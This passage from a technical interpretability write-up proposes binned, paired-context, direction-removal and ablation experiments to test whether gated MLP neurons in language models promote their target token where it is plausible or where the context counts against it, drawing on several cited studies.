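Testing the implausibility hypothesis requires positions where the context is evidence against the token, and the bins roughly identify them. If "again" makes up 0.1% of all tokens, the context is uninformative where the second model gives "again" a probability of 0.1%, but it is strong evidence against "again" where the probability is 0.0001%, perhaps after "the". The hypothesis predicts that the neuron raises "again" most strongly in the lowest bins.

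A peak in the middle is a serious possibility because that is where a change in score has the most effect. If p is the token's probability, a small change d in its score changes the probability by about

p · (1 − p) · d

Raising the score of "again" by 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points to its probability when that probability is 50%, but only 0.1 points when it is 1% or 99%. A neuron that fired only when "again" was already almost certain could therefore hardly change the prediction.

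*Universal Neurons* suggested such a peak for suppression neurons. It compared positions before a target token with all other positions, which couldn't test for a peak because showing one takes more than two groups. A correlation coefficient could also miss the peak, since it may be close to zero if the activation rises and then falls by the same amount.

A more informative test would sort the positions by both the second model's probability for the token and the probability that the neuron's own model gives it without the neuron. The missed cues described earlier are the positions where the first is high and the second is low. If a neuron raises its token mainly there, the token is plausible by the first measure and implausible by the second, so each hypothesis is right by one measure.

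### A correlation that the weights guarantee

It would be easier to bin the positions by the prior score of "again", since the logit lens needs no second model. But the prior score and the input reading come from the same vector x, so, as noted earlier, the weights alone can make them correlate. Write u for the centred unembedding direction of "again" and Σ for the covariance matrix of x over the text. The correlation between the two numbers is

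wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw · uᵀΣu)

where w is the input weight. If x varies equally in all directions, this is just the cosine between w and u.

The problem is worse for the activation. Suppose both reading weights lie exactly along minus-u and have length one, and let s be the component of x along u. The activation is then Swish(−s) · (−s), which is large where the prior score is very negative and has a small bump where the score is moderately positive. A plot of activation against prior score would seem to strongly support the implausibility hypothesis, even though the curve would follow from the neuron's formula alone.

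The model's own final probability doesn't fully avoid the problem, even with the neuron's contribution removed. For a neuron in the last layer, that probability comes from the same residual stream plus the output of one MLP. The actual next token and a second model's probability have no such built-in link to the readings. They may still correlate with the readings, because two good models will often predict the same word, but that correlation would reflect the model's behaviour on text.

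Artificial neurons would provide a useful baseline when the prior score is unavoidable. Each would keep the part of each of the real neuron's reading weights that lies along u and take the remainders from another neuron in the same layer. One would then repeat the analysis with many such neurons. If they produce the same curve as the real neuron, the curve follows from the real neuron's alignment with the token and is not evidence about the rest of its weights. Bolukbasi and colleagues used random directions for the same purpose. Without them, a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top lists would have looked like strong evidence.

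### Descriptions built from inputs and from outputs

The binned test requires a known target token and careful work on each neuron. To cover thousands of neurons, researchers have language models describe them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three sources of evidence for such descriptions. MaxAct uses the texts with the strongest activations. VocabProj applies the unembedding to the neuron's output vector and uses the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange sets the neuron to a high activation on random prompts and uses the tokens whose scores change most.

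They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the average peak activation was higher for the first five. For the output test, they set the neuron to high activations while the model containing it wrote text, then did the same with two other neurons chosen at random. A second language model had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. Guessing would be correct a third of the time.

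On the input test with 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MaxAct's descriptions passed 85.6% of the time, TokenChange's 74% and VocabProj's 71.2%. A more elaborate version of MaxAct reached 89.8%. The order reversed on the output test. For directions in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, for example, VocabProj's descriptions passed 56.5% of the time, TokenChange's 54.9% and MaxAct's 49.2%. Descriptions that combined all three methods generally did best on both tests.

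The 71.2% is weaker evidence for the plausibility hypothesis than it first appears. The tokens a neuron promotes often predict which sentences activate it, but a description unrelated to the neuron would pass about half the time. The test also uses the peak activation anywhere in a sentence, and sentences that fit the description "again" will probably contain the word, so a neuron that fires on "again" as the current token would pass as easily as one that fires before it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also didn't distinguish the tokens a neuron promotes from those it suppresses, a distinction needed to separate reinforcing neurons from restraining ones.

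The most useful neurons to test may be those whose input and output descriptions disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. One such feature fires on business and social topics and promotes words about war, as in "trade war". For the other 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. These features are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into many directions, only a few of them active at a time, so the percentages may differ for neurons. The same comparison on prediction neurons would give candidates for the binned test.

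### Descriptions from weights alone

ROTATE, Avrahamy and colleagues' method for splitting weight vectors, is one way to find out what else a neuron reads. It searches near a weight vector for a direction whose scores over the vocabulary have high kurtosis. It then hides the tokens that stand out and searches again, 50 times for each vector. The search needs no text, but Avrahamy and colleagues used both texts and tokens when they had a language model describe each component.

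They scored the components of 100 gate weights in each of four layers. Faithfulness is the share of components whose descriptions correctly predict what activates the neuron. Completeness measures how well the components cover the texts that activate the neuron most: a language model sees a text and five descriptions, and has to pick the one that belongs to the matching component. The best alternative took its components from sparse autoencoders:

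| | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, best autoencoder method | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, best autoencoder method | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
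| Completeness, random baseline | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE is clearly better than the alternatives, but in three of the four layers, more than 40% of its components fail the faithfulness test. A component that looks like minus-"again" in the weights may therefore have no visible effect on when the neuron fires.

ROTATE does best on moderate activations, where descriptions based on top examples are weakest. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the components into a description of each neuron and had a language model compare it with the description from the elaborate version of MaxAct. For texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, ROTATE's description won 63% to 69% of the comparisons, depending on the layer. It nearly tied with a baseline that used both top texts and top tokens on the 100 texts with the highest activations, and did better than that baseline on lower-ranked texts.

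ROTATE also produces separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. It divides the components of the input weight into those that favour a few tokens and those that count against a few, then combines each group with all the components of the gate weight. This suits a gated neuron better than a single description, but it assumes that the gate is open, so it covers only two of the four sign combinations. For the "again" neuron, the description of positive activations would cover texts such as the one on "door" but leave out those on "once", where the gate and input readings are both negative.

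The gate weight of the "these" neuron has one component that points toward "today" and another that points away from "these". Removing each component separately could show which one opens the gate at "the drop of a hat". Avrahamy and colleagues removed single components from gate weights in this way and recalculated the activations. The activation fell nearly to zero on texts that matched the removed component and stayed about the same on other texts.

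## Testing the hypotheses by intervention

A neuron's activation can rise with the plausibility of its target token even if plausibility has no effect on the neuron. Controlling for the current token doesn't rule this out. For example, if "again" often fits in stories about failure, a neuron that responds to failure will be more active where "again" is plausible, whatever the current token is. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change one of these factors and hold the others fixed.

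No published study has done this for a gated neuron with a target token, so most of the experiments described here are proposals. Related studies have tried parts of the method.

### Paired contexts

The simplest intervention changes the text. These two contexts differ in one word:

- "For the third time in its history, the river has flooded"
- "For the first time in its history, the river has flooded"

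The current token is "flooded" in both contexts, and the several tokens before it are also the same. "Again" could come next in the context with "third time", but it would contradict "first time" in the other.

An experimenter would collect a few hundred such pairs with many different current tokens, and use a second language model to check that "again" is much more likely in one member of each pair than in the other. The experimenter should settle the list before looking at the neuron, because choosing pairs afterwards could favour either hypothesis. The experimenter would then run OLMo-7B on both members of each pair and compare the neuron's readings and activation at the current token.

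In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built pairs in a similar way to study how models judge true and false statements. They replaced the fact asserted in a true statement with another of the same type and left the rest of the wording unchanged.

Changing a word always changes more than the plausibility of one token, so the test needs control pairs. In one control pair, replacing "third" with "fourth" should leave "again" about equally likely. Other control pairs should change the probability of a related word, such as "instead", but not that of "again". If the neuron's activation changes as much in the control pairs, the plausibility of "again" is probably not the cause.

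The plausibility hypothesis predicts a higher positive activation in the context where "again" fits better. The implausibility hypothesis predicts a higher positive activation in the other context, but only if that context makes "again" less likely than usual. Some pairs of contexts don't meet this condition, so they can't test the implausibility hypothesis. For example, "again" fits "the harbour is busy once" better than "the harbour is cleaned once", but it may be more likely than usual after both.

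The comparison should also include the sign combinations of the gate and input readings, because very different readings can produce nearly the same activation. Readings of 2 and 2 give an activation of 3.52, and readings of −1 and −13 give 3.50. A neuron could therefore switch from restoring "again" to reinforcing it without a visible change in its activation.

### Adding or removing the token's direction

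A more direct intervention changes the residual stream just before the neuron's MLP. Let û be the centred unembedding direction of the target token, scaled to length one, and let s be the component of x along û. The rest of x, which we can call x_rest, is perpendicular to û. Using Gerstner and Schütze's definitions of the two readings, each reading splits exactly into two parts:

x_gate = s · (w_gate · û) + w_gate · x_rest

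x_in = s · (w_in · û) + w_in · x_rest

In an earlier section, we split the "again" neuron's weights using w_out as the reference direction. Here we use the token's own direction, so the split also works for a neuron whose output weight only roughly matches its target token.

One could add c · û to x and compare the change in the neuron's activation with the change from random directions of the same length, but this would only measure the cosines between the reading weights and û a second time. Whatever the text is, the gate reading changes by c · (w_gate · û) and the input reading by c · (w_in · û), apart from a normalization correction below 1% for moderate values of c. If a reading weight has a cosine of −0.6 with û, the token's direction changes the reading about 38 times as much as a typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions. That difference would look like strong causal evidence for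 the implausibility hypothesis, even though it follows directly from the cosine.

Adding the direction several layers earlier would be more informative, because the layers in between could respond to it, but the results would be harder to interpret. Oskin found that a vector added before the second layer of a 12-layer model kept a tenth of its direction by the end, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. The experimenter would therefore have to measure how much of the added direction reaches the neuron.

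#### Removing the direction from natural inputs

The weights alone don't determine whether the token's direction makes the neuron fire on real text, because s and x_rest depend on the text. To test this, the experimenter takes the positions where the neuron fires strongly, sets s to its usual value and recomputes the activation. If the activation hardly changes, the neuron was responding to something other than the token's direction.

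The following example uses invented values for a neuron with w_gate · û = −0.7 and w_in · û = −0.8. For simplicity, the usual value of s is zero.

| Position | s | Gate reading (token part + rest) | Input reading (token part + rest) | Activation | After removing the token part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 2.10 + 0.20 = 2.30 | 2.40 + 0.10 = 2.50 | 5.23 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.35 + 1.95 = 2.30 | 0.40 + 2.10 = 2.50 | 5.23 | 3.58 |
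| C | 4 | −2.80 + 2.00 = −0.80 | −3.20 − 1.80 = −5.00 | 1.24 | −3.17 |

Positions A and B have the same readings, so they can't be distinguished from a list of top activations. Removing the evidence against the token eliminates nearly all of the firing at A but leaves more than two thirds of the activation at B. At C, where the residual stream contains evidence for the token, removing that evidence opens the gate, and the neuron switches from raising the token's score to lowering it.

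The activation is a product, so it doesn't split into a separate share for each part. At A, removing the token part from the gate reading alone eliminates about 95% of the activation, and so does removing it from the input reading alone. The experimenter should therefore report both readings as well as the activation.

Random directions are too weak a control, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the reading weights. A fairer control uses random directions with the same cosine to a reading weight as the token's direction. With a cosine of 0.6, removing such a direction eliminates on average 36% of the reading's departure from its usual value. The token's direction matters more than expected from the weights alone only if removing it eliminates more than that.

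At positions with two positive readings, the implausibility hypothesis predicts that s is unusually low and that restoring it to its usual value removes most of the activation. In the texts where "again" follows "once", the plausibility hypothesis predicts that s is unusually high and that the neuron stops promoting "again" when s is restored to its usual value. For a neuron in the last layer, anyone with the recorded vectors x could test these predictions without running the model again.

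### Ablating the neuron

Neither of these interventions shows whether the neuron is useful. To test that, the experimenter replaces the activation a with another value v and measures how the target token's probability and the loss change, both where the token fits and where it doesn't. There are three common choices of v:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to the neuron's average over a large text.
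- **Resampling ablation** sets it to the neuron's activation on another text.

In the last layer, the target token's score changes in proportion to v − a if we hold the final normalization fixed. With zero ablation, the change is the activation times a nearly constant factor, so comparing score changes between contexts would mostly repeat the comparison of activations. The loss adds new information because it also depends on how often the token actually follows.

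If the neuron is useful, ablating it should raise the loss where "again" fits under the plausibility hypothesis, or where the model treats "again" as implausible under the implausibility hypothesis. If the loss falls instead, the neuron was making the model's predictions worse in those contexts. As a control, the experimenter can ablate other neurons in the same layer that have similar activations but different target tokens.

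#### The choice of replacement

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the activations of a randomly chosen half of the channels inside Mistral 7B's attention heads and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct. Accuracy was 60.1% before ablation. It fell to 51.3% when they replaced each channel's activation with its most common value, 49.7% with mean ablation, 48.0% with zero ablation, and between 18% and 27% with values taken from random inputs.

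They suggest that an ablation does damage by removing information and can do more by putting the model into an unusual state. The random inputs included strings of random characters, so their results are a reason to resample from ordinary text rather than to avoid resampling. They also studied attention channels, half of them at a time, so the differences could be much smaller for a single MLP neuron.

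Ahmad and colleagues make the choice of replacement measurable. Take a pair of contexts in which a neuron has the activations a and a′. Let m be their average and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing a with v then corresponds to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values in the two contexts, and −1 sets it to its value in the other context.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "again" neuron has an activation of 1.5 where "again" fits and −0.5 where it doesn't, and that its average over all text is −0.3:

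| Replacement value | Dose where "again" fits | Dose where it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.3 (mean ablation) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| −2 (one possible resampled value) | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Mean ablation moves the activation 90% of the way to the other context's value where "again" fits, but only 10% where it doesn't. This would make the neuron seem to matter nine times as much in the first context, largely because of the replacement value. Swapping the activations within each pair avoids this problem because the dose is then −1 in both contexts. Pairs with nearly equal activations need care, because Δ is close to zero and a fixed replacement can give a very large dose. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation gave doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude.

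#### The final normalization

Ablation can also change the number by which the final normalization divides. Rushing and Nanda give a formula for an ablated component whose output no later component reads. If that number is S before the ablation and S′ after it, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in the component's direct effect

Scores here are relative to the average over all tokens. Suppose a token has a score of 10, a component contributes 0.3 of it, and removing the component makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The new score is 1.02 × (10 − 0.3) ≈ 9.89, so it falls by about 0.11 instead of 0.3. The fall is nearly two thirds smaller than expected, even though no other component's output has changed.

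Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one attention head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens the head promoted most. It was above 1 for 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate that the normalization might account for about 30% of the apparent compensation when researchers ablate attention heads. A single neuron usually changes the length of the residual stream much less than a head does, but its effect is also smaller. The safest approach is to run each ablation both with and without the normalization held fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons.

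#### Compensation that was there all along

If a neuron is before the last layer, later components can also compensate for the intervention and hide much of its effect. Researchers call this self-repair, a name that suggests the later components respond to the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components behave the same way before and after the ablation. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the difference between the answers "true" and "false". They changed these neurons' activations by different doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions, including many single neurons, contributed to the correct answer. They fitted a straight line for each direction r:

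contribution of r = own_r + γ_r · λ

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and the fitted lines also predicted the results at doses left out of the fit. The slope was negative for 52 of these directions, which means they worked against the main neurons even in the intact model. A later component that switched on only after damage would have given a flat line followed by a sudden rise.

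Neuron 38.7088 of Gemma-2-9B is one of these counterweights. In the intact model, it lowered the margin in favour of the correct answer by about 2.1, summed over a true and a false statement. When the researchers gave the main neurons the activations from the opposite statement, neuron 38.7088 instead raised the margin by about 1.1. It still opposed the main neurons' signal, but that signal now favoured the wrong answer. Changes in the final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the shift in the cases the researchers checked.

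This supports a simpler account of self-repair, at least for this task. But the researchers chose the 81 directions because their output favoured or opposed words about truth and falsity, so we can't use the 52 counterweights to estimate how common such components are. The study also doesn't rule out components that switch on only after an ablation.

A weakening neuron with an open gate naturally offsets changes in the output of earlier components. If an experimenter removes an earlier component that promotes "again", the "again" neuron's input reading rises, so the neuron adds more of "again" or subtracts less. This requires no special response to damage. Finding such a neuron by ablation therefore doesn't show that its purpose is to restore plausible tokens.

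### Ablating one sign combination

Ablating a gated neuron at every position mixes the effects of its four sign combinations. Kong and colleagues removed only the negative gate readings of selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, by replacing each one with zero just before the Swish function. This eliminates both closed-gate combinations.

They selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose gate readings were furthest from a bell curve, measured by the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other). These neurons can give very different readings for similar inputs.

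One control did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The other did it to the neurons closest to a bell curve, using enough of them to make general prediction about as bad as in the main experiment. This took 40% of all neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

Kong and colleagues then tested grammar with BLiMP and TSE, two collections of sentence pairs that differ only slightly, with one grammatical sentence in each pair. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%:

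| Model and test | Intact | Selected 1% | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

Removing the selected neurons' negative readings reduced Llama and Mistral almost to guessing on TSE, while the matched control slightly improved their scores. On eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the same removal increased Llama's errors by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 11 for the matched control. The damage in Llama was therefore more specific to grammar than a general loss of ability would be. The separation was weaker in Qwen, where the removal did more harm than the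 matched control on four of the eight other tests.

Another experiment reversed the sign of the gate's negative outputs in the top 2% of neurons without changing their size. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.5 to 2,277. Zeroing the same outputs did far less damage, so their sign matters as well as their size. In another analysis, the layers that separated similar inputs using two different negative readings were also the most vulnerable to zeroing. Kong and colleagues treat this only as suggestive, because zeroing gives both inputs the same reading and so damages this kind of separation.

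These results are strong evidence that small negative gate outputs can matter, but they don't show that these outputs promote plausible tokens. The experiments changed many neurons at once, in every layer, and the selection did not depend on target tokens.

A version for the "again" neuron would set the activation to zero only where both readings are negative, then do the same separately for each of the other three sign combinations. Zero is a natural replacement because the activation passes through zero whenever either reading changes sign. In the last layer, changing the activation at one position can't affect the predictions at other positions, so the four changes in total loss add up exactly to the effect of zeroing the neuron everywhere.

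If the reinforcing combination is useful, removing it should raise the loss, mainly where "again" follows. Reversing its sign should raise the loss further. If the restoring combination is useful, removing the activations with two positive readings should also raise the loss. Either result could occur without the other, and ablating the whole neuron could hide both effects if another combination is harmful.

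### One neuron or many

A single neuron may be the wrong unit for these tests, because many neurons can write partly along "again" and their contributions add up. In Oskin's main model, eight components (neurons and attention channels) were typically enough to produce a prediction with all the others at that position set to zero. Eight random components were never enough in 115 attempts. Across 12 released models, the typical number ranged from 2 to 16.

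Choosing a group by output weight alone would miss many of its members. Oskin found that in gated models, nearly half of the components supporting a prediction had negative activations. A neuron whose w_out points along minus-"again" therefore belongs in the group at positions where its activation is negative.

A further problem is that the minus-"again" part of a reading weight could be an interference weight. Transformer Circuits Thread's work describes these as useless or harmful connections, such as the one from "IN" to "utions".

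Even when a connection affects a component, another connection may cancel its effect. In the one-layer model from that study, one component fires on line breaks in lists of code declarations. Earlier code tokens make it fire, even though its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. Position information also arrives through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. A minus-"again" part in a reading weight could similarly cancel against another of the neuron's inputs.

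The study measures a connection's effectiveness (how much it changes the model's output) separately from its helpfulness (how much the loss rises without it). The same distinction can be applied to neurons. As described earlier, the "again" neuron's largest positive activations, on words such as "door", probably have little effect on the output, so they could be interference that remains because removing it would barely lower the loss.

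To find out whether the group is a better unit of analysis than the single neuron, an experimenter could ablate the neuron alone, then together with the other neurons that affect "again" most, and compare each result with that of ablating a random set of the same size. One reason to ablate neurons together is that in models with two main neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that changing both by a small amount affected later components more than the two separate changes added together.

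If ablating the neurons together has a clear effect but ablating each one alone does not, the hypotheses should be about the group's combined contribution to "again". In the last layer, that contribution is the sum of what each neuron adds to the token's score. The paired contexts and the binned test would then use this sum instead of a single neuron's activation.

### Outcomes and what they would support

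The table applies to a neuron whose output weight points toward its target token. "Proposed" marks a test that no study has run on a gated neuron of this kind.

| Intervention | Outcome | Would support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired contexts | Positive activation is higher where the token fits, but not in control pairs | Plausibility hypothesis | Proposed |
| Paired contexts | Positive activation is higher where the context counts against the token | Implausibility hypothesis | Proposed |
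| Paired contexts | Control pairs show an equal change | The neuron responds to something else | Proposed |
| Removing the token's direction | Activations with two positive readings mostly disappear, and s was unusually low | Implausibility hypothesis | Proposed |
| Removing the token's direction | Positive activations with two negative readings disappear or reverse, and s was unusually high | Plausibility hypothesis, for that sign combination | Proposed |
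| Removing the token's direction | The activation changes no more than with the matched directions | No special role for the target token | Proposed |
| Ablating the neuron | Loss rises where the token fits | A useful neuron, as the plausibility hypothesis expects | Proposed |
| Ablating the neuron | Loss rises where the model counts against the token | A useful neuron, as the implausibility hypothesis expects | Proposed |
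| Ablating two negative readings only | Loss rises, mainly where the token follows | Plausibility hypothesis, through a nearly closed gate | Proposed; Kong and colleagues removed all negative gate readings from groups of neurons |
| Ablating two positive readings only | Loss rises where the model counts against the token | Implausibility hypothesis | Proposed |
| Ablating the neuron alone and in a group | Only the group has a clear effect | Hypotheses about the group, not the single neuron | Proposed |
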